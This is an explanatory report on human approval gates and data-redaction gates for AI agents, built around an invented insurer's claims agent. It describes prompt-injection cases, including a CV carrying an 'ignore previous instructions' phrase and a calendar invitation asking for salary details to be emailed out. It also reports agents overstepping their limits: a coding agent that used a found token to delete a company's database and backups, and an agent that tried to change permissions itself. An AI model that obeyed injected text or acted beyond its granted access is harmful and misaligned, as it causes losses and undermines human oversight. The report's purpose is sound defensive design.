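# Human approval and data redaction as gates on high-risk AI agent actions

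## What approval gates and redaction gates are

An approval gate holds an AI agent's risky action until an authorised person approves or rejects it. A redaction gate masks sensitive data, such as names, account numbers and passwords, in text that enters or leaves the agent's language model. Developers add these gates when an agent can do real damage. Cloudflare's guide for people who build agents on its platform, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, lists payments, deletions and external communications as the operations that need oversight. Approval while the agent runs is already common, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that have it.

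Approval gates and redaction gates are both policy gates, which are checks outside the model that allow, refuse, alter or suspend what the agent is about to do or see. Their position outside the model is the most important part of this definition because of how an agent runs.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text. It cannot send an email or query a database, and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who use the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software around the model, the harness, does the running. An agent is the two together, working in a loop:

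1. The harness sends the model a prompt. It contains the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those tools with particular arguments (issue a refund, claim 311, £45).
3. The harness reads the tool call and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
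5. The model replies again, and the loop continues until a reply contains no tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one turn of this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model emits a call to a shell tool with a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command and appends the file's contents to the input, under the same identifier as the call. The next request to the model includes everything that came before it. This matters for privacy because an account number that enters the conversation once is sent to the model again with every later request, until the harness shortens the history.

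An approval gate belongs between steps 2 and 3, when the action is still text that hasn't been executed, so a refusal leaves nothing to undo. A redaction gate belongs wherever text enters or leaves the model. This covers the user's message at step 1, the tool's result at step 4, the final answer, and the arguments of any call that sends text elsewhere.

A gate in the developer's harness can only hold tool calls that pass through the harness before they run. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished by the time the reply reaches the developer. Anyone who builds a gate therefore has to know where each tool runs.

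From here on, this report uses the invented example of an insurer whose claims agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day. Of these, 1,600 read claim files, policy documents and incoming emails. Another 300 send messages to claimants, garages and other outsiders, and 80 pay refunds under £200. The last 20 make large payouts or change bank details. These 20 calls, 1% of the total, are the ones that could each lose the insurer serious money.

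### What a gate can do with a tool call

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives a policy gate four possible outcomes: allow, deny, require approval, and transform. For the claims agent, the gate might allow a read of a claim file, deny any call that deletes a claim, and hold a change of bank details until someone approves it. Transforming includes masking, such as removing an account number from a file before it reaches the model.

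In their algorithm, the gate first evaluates the call against its policies and logs the decision. If the call is denied, the caller gets an error. If the policies require approval, the gate sends the call to a person, and a rejection also returns an error. Once the call is allowed or approved, the gate applies any changes to the arguments, runs the tool, redacts the output, logs the outcome and returns the redacted output. The same call can therefore go through an approval gate before it runs and a redaction gate afterward.

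Other systems use different sets of outcomes. *Agentao* (2026), a harness that developers can embed in other software, has three (allow, prompt and deny) and chooses one based on the tool, its arguments, the state of the run and the policy in force. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, to each tool call. A hook can return one of four decisions: allow, deny, ask the user, or defer the call so that another program can resume it later. It can also rewrite the call's arguments. If several hooks disagree, deny takes precedence over defer, defer over ask, and ask over allow.

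*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around models, distinguishes human approval before an action from review afterwards, when a person inspects the result. Of the two, only approval is a gate. Review afterwards may be fine for a draft report, but it comes too late to stop a payout to a stranger's account.

How much a gate stops depends heavily on what it checks. Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded sequences of tool calls against simulated tools in 225 runs, turning a fifth of the eligible calls into unsafe or invalid ones. Checking the format of the arguments blocked none of the unsafe actions, even with lists of permitted and forbidden tools added. Limits on the arguments themselves, together with budgets for calls and retries, blocked 60%, and adding approvals and redaction raised that to 68%. Meanwhile, the share of tasks completed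 fell from 36% to 7%.

Those completion rates should not worry an insurer too much. The experiment used no language model, and the experimenters made the tools fail on purpose, which is why even the ungated runs mostly failed. But the pattern across the settings makes sense. A gate that checks only the name "refund" treats £20 and £20,000 the same. Strict rules do interfere with legitimate work, and somebody has to measure how much.

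### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

The simplest control would be an instruction in the prompt, such as "never change bank details without a person's approval." Instructions like this are worth writing. According to Bolin, Codex's own prompt includes a message describing which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user for permission.

Some evidence also suggests that written guidance improves an agent's work. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy layer that IBM built for its agent CUGA. On 26 back-office tasks, the agent succeeded 46% of the time with no policies and 78% with five. Much of the gain came from text that the model reads, such as step-by-step procedures and warnings about unreliable tools. But the paper calls adherence to such instructions "inherently probabilistic", because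 the model has to interpret and follow them. If the claims agent obeyed its sentence about bank details 99 times in 100 and made 20 sensitive calls a day, one call would go through without approval about every five days.

That also assumes nobody is trying to make the agent disobey. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. The Record, a cyber-security news site, describes a recruiting system that reads a CV with a hidden instruction to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The claims agent is exposed to the same attack because it reads emails and attachments from strangers, and in its case the attack could lead to payments.

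The weakness lies in how models take in text. The insurer's rules and the stranger's email reach the model in one stream, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train models to prioritize real instructions, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks, but the NCSC regards all of these as attempts to impose the distinction on a system that lacks it. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC post's author as thinking it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a similarly complete fix.

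The magazine describes the existing defences as doomed to failure, a stronger claim than the NCSC's own description of them as "a vibrant area of research". The defences may well make attacks rarer, but they can also backfire. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The NCSC suggests treating the model as a confusable deputy, meaning something with real authority that an outsider can trick into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. On that view, the decision about a dangerous call should be made where the outsider's text cannot sway it. Zhou and colleagues describe taking constraints out of the prompt and writing them as rules that the harness enforces. *ActGov* (2026) does this with a gate between the model and the tools. A call runs only if it falls within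 the minimum permissions for the task and breaks no security rule. A separate model supplies a few labels, such as where a call's argument came from, and the gate applies the rules to them. A wrong label could still lead to a wrong decision, but this is a much narrower weakness than relying on a model to judge whether the whole action is safe.

The gate should examine the tool call itself, because there are far more ways to phrase a request to delete a database than there are tools that can do it. In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, a user asks the agent CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and a filter on incoming requests blocks the request. A reworded request then gets past the filter, and the agent writes code to drop a database. A second check scans that code for tool calls, finds a sensitive one and pauses the run until a person confirms. The demonstration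 is staged, so it doesn't show how often either check would fail in practice.

Even a gate of this kind controls only the actions routed through it, so builders pair it with credential confinement, which keeps the credentials for an action where only the gate can use them.

### Wrong effects and disclosure

Approval gates are meant to prevent actions that are wrong or unauthorised, such as sending money to the wrong account, deleting a record, or promising a claimant something the insurer never meant to promise. Redaction gates are meant to keep data from anyone who should not have it, which may include the company that hosts the model, a person who reads the logs, or the recipient of an email.

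Masking data does not prevent an action's effects. A payment to a fraudster is still lost even if every name in the conversation was replaced with a label. Masking data after an action does not undo it either. In Claude Code, a hook that runs after a tool can replace the tool's output, but Anthropic warns that this changes only what the model receives. By then the tool has already written any files and sent any network requests. Monitoring records also keep the original output, so a copy of the data remains unmasked.

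Approval does little to limit disclosure to the model. Most disclosure happens during the 1,600 reads, which are harmless as actions and which no insurer would pay people to approve one by one. Even if an insurer did, the reviewer would see the request for a claim file before the file arrived, and might not know that page four contains a medical report. The approval request can also leak data, because it shows the details to one more person.

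The two gates overlap on the 300 outgoing messages, because sending a letter is an effect and the letter may also disclose something. A reviewer could notice that a letter quotes another claimant's injuries. A redaction gate might mask the injuries, but a gate that only recognises types of data could not determine whose they were, and it might also mask the name and claim number that the letter needs.

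LangChain's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for a widely used framework for building agents, describes human approval and the masking of PII (personally identifiable information) as separate components that a developer can combine in one agent. The masking component can replace a value with a label, hide all but its last digits, swap it for a scrambled code, or stop with an error. By default it checks only the user's messages, and the developer has to turn on checking for the model's output and for tool results. An insurer that kept the defaults would mask very little of its claimants' data, because nearly all of it reaches the model through tool results.

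### One change of bank details

Here is how one of the day's 20 sensitive calls might go at the invented insurer, with both gates in place.

1. An email arrives in the name of Maria Hughes, whose claim the insurer has just settled for £6,400. It asks for payment into a new account. The agent calls the tool that reads email, and the policy gate allows the call.
2. Before the email reaches the model, the redaction gate swaps the name for [PERSON_1] and the new account number for [ACCOUNT_1]. These are placeholders, labels that stand in for masked values. The gate keeps the real values in a table that the model cannot read.
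3. The model reads the masked email and emits a tool call: `change_bank_details(claim="C-20817", payee="[PERSON_1]", account="[ACCOUNT_1]")`.
4. The harness passes the call to the policy gate. One of the gate's rules covers every change of bank details, so it suspends the call. The payment system still holds the old account.
5. The gate looks up the real values and sends an approval request to a claims supervisor, who is entitled to see them. It contains the claim, the old and new account numbers, and the address that the email came from.
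6. The supervisor notices that the address differs from the one on file, and phones Ms Hughes on her recorded number. She has not changed her bank. The supervisor rejects the request.
7. The agent receives the rejection and its reason as the result of its tool call. It leaves the account alone and flags the claim for the fraud team.

If Ms Hughes had confirmed the change, the gate would have put the real account number back into the call, run the call, masked the confirmation and returned it to the model.

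The email was an ordinary fraud with no prompt injection, and the model did what a helpful clerk might have done. The redaction gate alone would have kept Ms Hughes's name from being sent to the model, but the insurer would still have paid £6,400 to a stranger. If the insurer had used only the approval gate, the supervisor would still have stopped the change, but the model would have received Ms Hughes's name and the account number at step 2, before anyone at the insurer looked at the case.

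## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The supervisor saw the request about Ms Hughes's account because somebody at the insurer had written a rule for changes of bank details. The agent makes 2,000 calls a day, and the insurer needs a rule for each kind of call. Sending every call to a person would be impractical because, at £1 a review, it would cost £2,000 a day, mostly for reviewing calls that open files. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes continuous human oversight of every agent workflow as impractical at scale.

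### What makes an action risky

The first consideration is usually whether an action can be reversed. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails outsiders. It adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract. The test is therefore whether the insurer could still undo the consequences when somebody notices the mistake. It can change bank details back in a few seconds, but may be unable to recover £6,400 already paid into a stranger's account.

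The value at risk is the most the insurer could lose through the call, and the call may not show this amount. For example, a change of bank details contains no amount, but the value at risk is whatever the insurer will next pay into that account.

Actions that affect people outside the company deserve more caution than those that affect only its internal work. A colleague can correct a wrong note in a claim file, but a letter that promises payment may commit the insurer to paying. It also matters how sensitive the data is, since the same email tool can send an appointment time or a medical report.

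Actions that have a legal effect on a person, such as refusing a claim or turning down a loan, need their own category because the company may lose nothing when they go wrong. If the agent wrongly refuses a £900 claim, the claimant loses £900 and the insurer keeps the money. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection for a similar reason.

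IMDA treats the likelihood of a mistake separately from its severity. It lists factors that raise the likelihood, including the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. The same refund is therefore riskier when a stranger's email prompts it than when a clerk requests it. Unusual behaviour is also a warning sign. IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median. An equivalent for the claims agent might be a refund on a claim that closed three years ago.

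No single property, such as irreversibility, is enough to decide whether an action needs approval. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. An insurer that required approval for every such action would review all 300 messages, 80 small refunds and 20 sensitive calls, a total of 400 requests a day.

### Three tiers

A common answer is to sort actions into tiers. Here is a scheme with three of them, applied to the claims agent.

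| Tier | What the gate does | The claims agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Allows the call and logs it | Reading claim files, policy documents and emails |
| Run and notify | Allows the call and tells a named person | Refunds under £200 to the account on file; routine messages to an address on file |
| Wait for approval | Suspends the call until someone decides | Large payouts; changes of bank details; letters that refuse a claim, admit liability or contain medical details |

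The gate should deny actions that the agent never needs, such as deleting a claim, rather than place them in one of these tiers. It's even better to give the agent no tool for them.

The middle tier is easy to get wrong because a notification helps only if the person who reads it can still act on it. If a refund leaves the bank at once, staff learn about a mistake too late to stop it. The insurer could hold the day's refunds for a payment run at 5pm, giving staff a few hours to cancel any of them. Emails are harder to delay, because holding them long enough for anyone to read them would annoy claimants.

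IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, limits the agent it uses for its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software into live use.

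The question of whether a person can realistically review an action is worth adopting, because approval is a formality if nobody can judge the action in the time available. In that case, the builder has to either set hard limits on the action or not let the agent take it at all.

Dayos's treatment of password resets and access requests looks doubtful, though. It counts them as fully reversible, and the only person involved is the user who asked. If that user is an impostor, a second reset will not undo whatever they read in the meantime. This is the same problem as in Ms Hughes's case, and such requests belong in a higher tier unless another check establishes who is asking. The case study reports that the company saved $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for any tier. It is therefore evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but much weaker evidence that Dayos drew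 the lines between tiers in the right places.

### Single actions or whole plans

Approval can also apply to an agent's plan. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, and a person approves, rejects or edits them before it starts. IMDA suggests editing for complex cases, where approving or rejecting the plan may not be enough.

Approving a whole plan instead of each step means fewer requests, and it shows the reviewer how the steps fit together. Suppose the agent is about to pay 12 garages a total of £9,300 after a hailstorm. Each payment of about £775 would look ordinary as a separate request, but a reviewer who sees all 12 in one list might notice that two of the invoices are for the same car.

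The problem with approving a plan is that the agent writes it before it knows all the details. It may write "pay the garages for completed repairs" before it has read any invoices, and get the amounts and account numbers later, perhaps from a fraudster's email. Agents also deviate from their plans, which IMDA lists among the ways they fail. If the reviewer approved only a sentence of prose, the gate has nothing precise to compare the later tool calls with.

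The approved plan should therefore contain the important details in a form software can check. For the garages, that means 12 claim numbers, 12 accounts and 12 amounts. The gate lets through the calls that match and suspends any that don't. Approving a plan this way suits groups of similar actions whose details are known in advance. When the details depend on something the agent will read along the way, the reviewer needs to see the individual action once its arguments are known. Changes of bank details nearly always need this kind of individual review.

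### Lists of tools and rules that read the arguments

The simplest way to put tiers into software is a fixed list that assigns each tool to a tier. Anyone can check such a list in a few minutes. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, starts from defaults of this kind, according to IMDA. It reads files without asking but asks before it edits a file, runs a command or fetches something from the network.

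A list works well when a tool does one narrow thing. It works badly for a tool such as `refund`, where the risk depends on the amount, and worse for a tool that runs any command the agent writes. In an example from IMDA's account of CodeBuddy, a developer has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation. If a later command begins the same way but also writes a file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again, even though the pattern is on the approved list.

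Rules that check the arguments can be much more precise, but they are easier to get wrong. The rule has to take its facts from a source the agent cannot write to. If `refund` has an argument called `customer_verified`, the agent fills it in, so an email that fools the agent will also get the refund past the rule. The gate should instead look up the account on file in the payment system. The rule also has to use the same units as the tool, because a limit of 200 meant as pounds becomes £2 if the tool counts in pence.

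Some calls won't be covered by any existing rule, such as those to a tool that a developer added last week. IMDA recommends denying by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action with no approval policy, and when the human supervisors can't be reached. Pausing an unfamiliar call for a person to review would also work, provided that the call never runs without explicit approval.

A builder will probably want both a list of tools and rules based on the arguments in each call. The list covers tools that are always harmless or always forbidden, and the rules cover the few that remain.

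### Running totals

A rule that applies to each call separately can miss large losses that build up from small payments. The claims agent may refund anything under £200 without approval, and it makes 80 such refunds a day. If every one came to £199, the insurer would pay out £15,920 a day, or about £350,000 in a month of 22 working days, and nobody would ever receive an approval request. This could happen without an attack if the agent misread one clause of a policy.

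IMDA recommends rate limits, which cap how often an agent may use a tool. They would catch an agent stuck in a loop, but they would not catch this, because 80 refunds a day is the normal rate. The gate has to add up the money as well as count the calls. For the claims agent the rule might look like this:

```
refund(claim, amount, account)

run and notify, if
    amount is under £200
    and account is the one the payment system holds for this claim
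    and refunds on this claim in the last 30 days, plus amount, are under £200
    and all refunds in the last 24 hours, plus amount, are under £7,000
otherwise
    wait for approval
```

The third condition stops the agent from paying a £600 refund as four payments of £150. The last condition limits the damage if the agent repeats a mistake across many claims. If the average refund is £60, a normal day's refunds total £4,800, so a £7,000 limit leaves room for a busy day. A further limit on the total paid to each receiving account would catch small refunds on many claims that all go to the same account.

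Several details decide whether such a limit holds:

- The gate should keep the count itself, across all agents. If each of five agents has its own £7,000 limit, the real limit is £35,000.
- The window should roll. A total that resets at midnight allows £7,000 at 11.55pm and another £7,000 ten minutes later.
- Checking the total and adding to it have to be one step. Suppose a claim has had £150 in refunds and two calls for £40 arrive together. If the gate checks both before it records either, each appears to bring the total to £190, and the claim ends up at £230.
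- When a call exceeds a total, the approval request should show the whole series. A reviewer who sees only the latest £40 will naturally approve it.

Reading one claim file is routine, but reading 10,000 in a night looks like someone copying the database. The insurer can limit the total number of files read, messages sent and records changed, just as it can limit total money.

### What a review is worth

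The £200 threshold has so far come from nowhere. A short calculation gives a way to choose it.

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without a gate, the insurer expects to lose p × L on each action. With a gate, the reviewer still misses a share 1 − d of the wrong ones, so the expected loss is p × L × (1 − d), and the insurer also pays c. The gate saves money when

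p × L × d > c

Dividing by p × d gives the break-even loss, c / (p × d). Suppose that 1% of actions are wrong and a review costs £1, or about two and a half minutes of a reviewer's time at £25 an hour. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions, the break-even loss is £200. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, the rate researchers measured in one experiment, the break-even loss rises to about £735. An insurer that assumed a 50% catch rate when the true rate was 13.6% would lose money, on average, by reviewing payments between £200 and £735.

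Besides taking up a reviewer's time, a review makes claimants wait while the request is queued, and reviewers sometimes reject actions that were fine. If they wrongly reject 2% of good actions and each mistake costs £15 to sort out, the average cost of a review rises by about 30p, and the break-even loss at d = 0.5 rises from £200 to £260.

These costs can make up most of the expense of running an agent. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, against 20 to 25% for the model's tokens. The figure covers one agent and comes second-hand from a vendor, so it is weak evidence of what a claims department would pay, but it suggests that c is worth measuring.

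A more expensive review can produce a larger net gain, because c and d tend to rise together. For a change of bank details with £6,400 at stake and p still at 1%, a £1 glance that catches 13.6% of the wrong changes saves £8.70 on average, a net gain of £7.70. A ten-minute review with a phone call to the claimant costs about £4. If it catches 90% of the wrong changes, it saves £57.60 on average, a net gain of over £53. The 90% is an invented figure, but the call would have to be very unreliable for the glance to be the better choice.

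Reviewing the small refunds together makes more sense. Reviewing 80 refunds averaging £60 separately would cost £80 a day and save £24 if reviewers caught half the errors. One person could read the whole list before the 5pm payment run in 12 minutes, at a cost of £5. That would also save £24 at the same catch rate, and about £6.50 even if the reviewer caught only 13.6% of the errors.

Once a gate is running, the insurer can measure p × d without knowing p or d, because the product is the share of requests that reviewers rightly reject. If they rightly reject one request in 200, the gate saves money when the average loss exceeds 200 times the cost of a review. A very low share may mean that the agent is good and the insurer can loosen the gate, or that reviewers have stopped checking properly. IMDA warns that a low rate of rejections and changes can be a sign of rubber-stamping. To tell which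 explanation is right, the insurer needs to recheck a sample of approved requests carefully.

### Where the calculation fails

The test works poorly for rare, enormous losses. Suppose that deleting the claims database would cost the insurer £20 million, and that reviewers catch half of the wrong deletions (d = 0.5). A review is then worth £10 if one deletion call in a million is wrong, but only 10p if one in a hundred million is. The insurer could not tell from its own records which rate is correct, because its claims agent takes 500 days to make a million calls of all kinds. The test also relies on an average loss, which is a poor guide when a single loss would close the company. Even with review, half of the wrong deletions would go through. It is better to deny the agent such actions, as Dayos does, and to keep backups that the agent cannot reach.

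More often p is unknown because the agent is new. Even after 300 actions without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 1% (when n trials produce no failures, 3/n is a rough upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence). An insurer can start by requiring approval for a whole class of actions and relax the rule as the number of error-free actions grows.

That works for honest mistakes, which occur at a fairly steady rate, but not for attacks. The chance that a change of bank details is fraudulent may be close to zero for months, then close to one on the day somebody sends the agent a well-made email. Attackers also learn where the thresholds are. If a stranger's text could trigger an action, the insurer should assume that someone will try to trigger it, and should look mainly at L.

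Finally, L is the insurer's own loss, which is zero or less for the wrongly refused £900 claim, so under this calculation that refusal would never go to a person. The insurer could, and arguably should, include the claimant's loss, but in some of these cases the law determines whether the refusal must go to a person, regardless of the calculation.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws bear directly on human oversight. Both are regulations, so they bind companies without any further national law.

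Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

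The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article does not generally require people to approve actions in advance. An approval gate is one way to make overriding possible, but for some systems a stop button and good monitoring might be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has some exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

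Under Article 26, deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). A junior clerk who is not allowed to reject the agent's requests would not meet that standard.

Neither duty applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, according to another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

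These rules may well not apply to the claims agent, which pays for car damage. For insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so an agent that set health premiums would be high-risk.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers any industry. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the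 decision.

Refusing a substantial claim could easily be such a decision. If a supervisor at an approval gate weighs each of the agent's refusals and can change the outcome, the decision is no longer solely automated. A supervisor who clicks "approve" on every refusal adds very little, and an insurer that relied on those clicks would have a weak argument that its decisions weren't solely automated. For an insurer that deals only with people in the UK, the relevant text is the UK's own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025.

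### What Singapore's guidance recommends

IMDA's framework is not binding. Singapore's digital ministry launched it in January 2026, and the announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance to organisations. IMDA published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is more useful than Article 14 for drawing up a list of actions that need approval, because it names kinds of action, including high-stakes, irreversible and unusual ones. It also suggests letting users set their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, and advises organisations to audit the reviewers, for instance by tracking how quickly they respond.

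On 3 July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a paper with financial and technology companies, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, it is aimed at agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, approving credit applications or settling insurance claims. The claims agent is an agent of this kind.

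SAFR checks each decision an agent makes before it is executed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four parts: a check of the agent's identity, a repository of the institution's rules, an engine that applies them, and a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The engine can execute the action automatically, let it proceed under observation, escalate it to a person, or deny it. The first three outcomes correspond closely to the three tiers, and denial is an additional outcome.

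The SAFR paper from Singapore's financial regulator does not currently impose any obligation on banks or insurers there. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate what future guidance might contain.

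## Placing the approval gate where the agent cannot act without it

A rule that changes to bank details need approval has no effect until software applies it. The insurer could put the rule in the prompt, the harness, a gateway (a separate service between the agents and their tools), or the target system that carries out the action (here, the payment system).

| Place | What the check can use | What it misses | What it costs to maintain |
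|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole conversation, including the user's purpose | It has no power to stop a call | Little to write, but each new model needs fresh tests |
| Harness | The tool call, its arguments and the history of the run | Actions that do not pass through this harness | A separate version for each agent framework |
| Gateway | The tool call, the caller's identity and totals across all agents | The reason for the call, unless the harness sends it; calls by any other route | One set of rules, but developers must connect every tool and keep the service running |
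| Target system | The exact operation and the record it would change | The task and the conversation; often, who is behind the credential | Changes to each application, some of which other companies own |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, sorts the possible places for a check into six categories. It finds that checks closer to the resource have more power to stop an action but less information about the task than checks closer to the model.

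### The prompt

An accident in April 2026 shows what can happen when a prompt is the main protection. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task. According to the founder's account in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups at its hosting provider, Railway, in nine seconds.

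The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent later cited this rule as one it had violated, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Read literally, the rule also did not cover a database at a hosting company. Rewording it would not have made it enforceable, because nothing outside the model was checking it.

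Models also differ widely in how they respond to the same attack. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight scenarios adapted from recorded failures of real agents. Each model faced each scenario five times, and a single dangerous tool call counted as a failure. The models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. The most expensive model refused half. An insurer that relies on its prompt therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

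### The harness

The harness, the software that runs the agent, is the natural place to pause a run because it already holds the tool call and everything the agent has read so far. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal assistants that builds permission checks into the harness, so a high-risk call cannot proceed until the user authorises it.

The trouble is covering every framework the agents use. If they use three, the insurer's developers have to maintain three copies of the bank-details rule and update them all when a threshold changes. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* about policies embedded in application code, although they work for a company that proposes a central policy layer as the solution.

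A harness also often runs on the same machine as the agent's tools. If one of those tools can write files, a misled agent might change the settings that contain the rules. The insurer should keep those settings where the agent's account cannot write to them, or move the decision to another machine.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a service on another machine that receives each tool call from the harness and runs it, refuses it or holds it for approval. One set of rules covers every agent. The gateway can also enforce the shared £7,000 limit on refunds, whereas separate harnesses would each count only their own refunds.

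Kodathala tested a gateway that allowed payments only to known payees, using banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway blocked all seven tool calls prompted by injected text, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. Neither of the two models had completed an attack without the gateway, so in this test it did more harm than good. Much of that harm came from refusing actions outright. An insurer that regularly pays new garages could instead suspend the first payment to each one for approval.

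Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Kodathala's gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to reach a decision. Surapani and colleagues expect tens to hundreds of milliseconds for more elaborate checks, such as tracing where each argument came from. At 200 milliseconds a call, checking the claims agent's 2,000 daily calls would add less than seven minutes of delay in total.

### The target system

The target system is the last place to stop an action, and a check there applies whichever route the call took. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala gives the example of a test of an agent whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself.

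In Vuppala's design, the application rejects any change made through the agent's connection. Only a separate service can change permissions, and it takes the details from the approval record rather than from the agent. The insurer's payment system could similarly accept new bank details only from the gateway and named staff.

The target system can also make a mistake reversible. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted storage for 48 hours, but Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the interface now has the 48-hour delay too. Railway also recovered PocketOS's data. Such a delay gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion, though it is not an approval gate.

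### Why one place is not enough

Surapani and colleagues describe an invented case that shows what a gateway check and a harness check each lack. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains text asking the assistant to email the user's salary details to an outside address. If the assistant then proposes this email, a gateway in front of the email service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient. Without more context, the gateway has to either refuse all outside email or let this one through. A check in the harness can refuse this email because the user asked only for a summary and the request came from an invitation. But if a call bypasses the harness, only a check at the email service can stop it.

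The sensible arrangement is to combine controls in the harness, the gateway and the payment system. When the claims agent proposes new bank details for Ms Hughes, the harness can pass on to the gateway that the account number came from an incoming email. The gateway applies the rule and holds the call, and the payment system accepts the change only from the gateway. Since the harness is closer to the agent and easier to corrupt, the gateway should use its information only to make a decision stricter, and never to loosen one because of a note such as "the claimant has been verified".

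### Credential confinement

Even a well-designed gateway fails if the password for the payment system is also stored in a settings file on the agent's machine. An agent that can read that file could call the payment system directly, so the gateway would check only the requests the agent happened to send through it.

Credential confinement closes this other route. For the insurer it would work like this:

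1. The gateway stores the payment system's credential, and no copy exists on the agent's machine.
2. The harness has a different credential, which only lets it submit calls to the gateway.
3. The agent proposes a change of bank details, and the harness sends the call to the gateway.
4. If a supervisor approves the call, the gateway adds the payment credential and sends the call to the payment system.
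5. The gateway returns the result to the harness without the credential.

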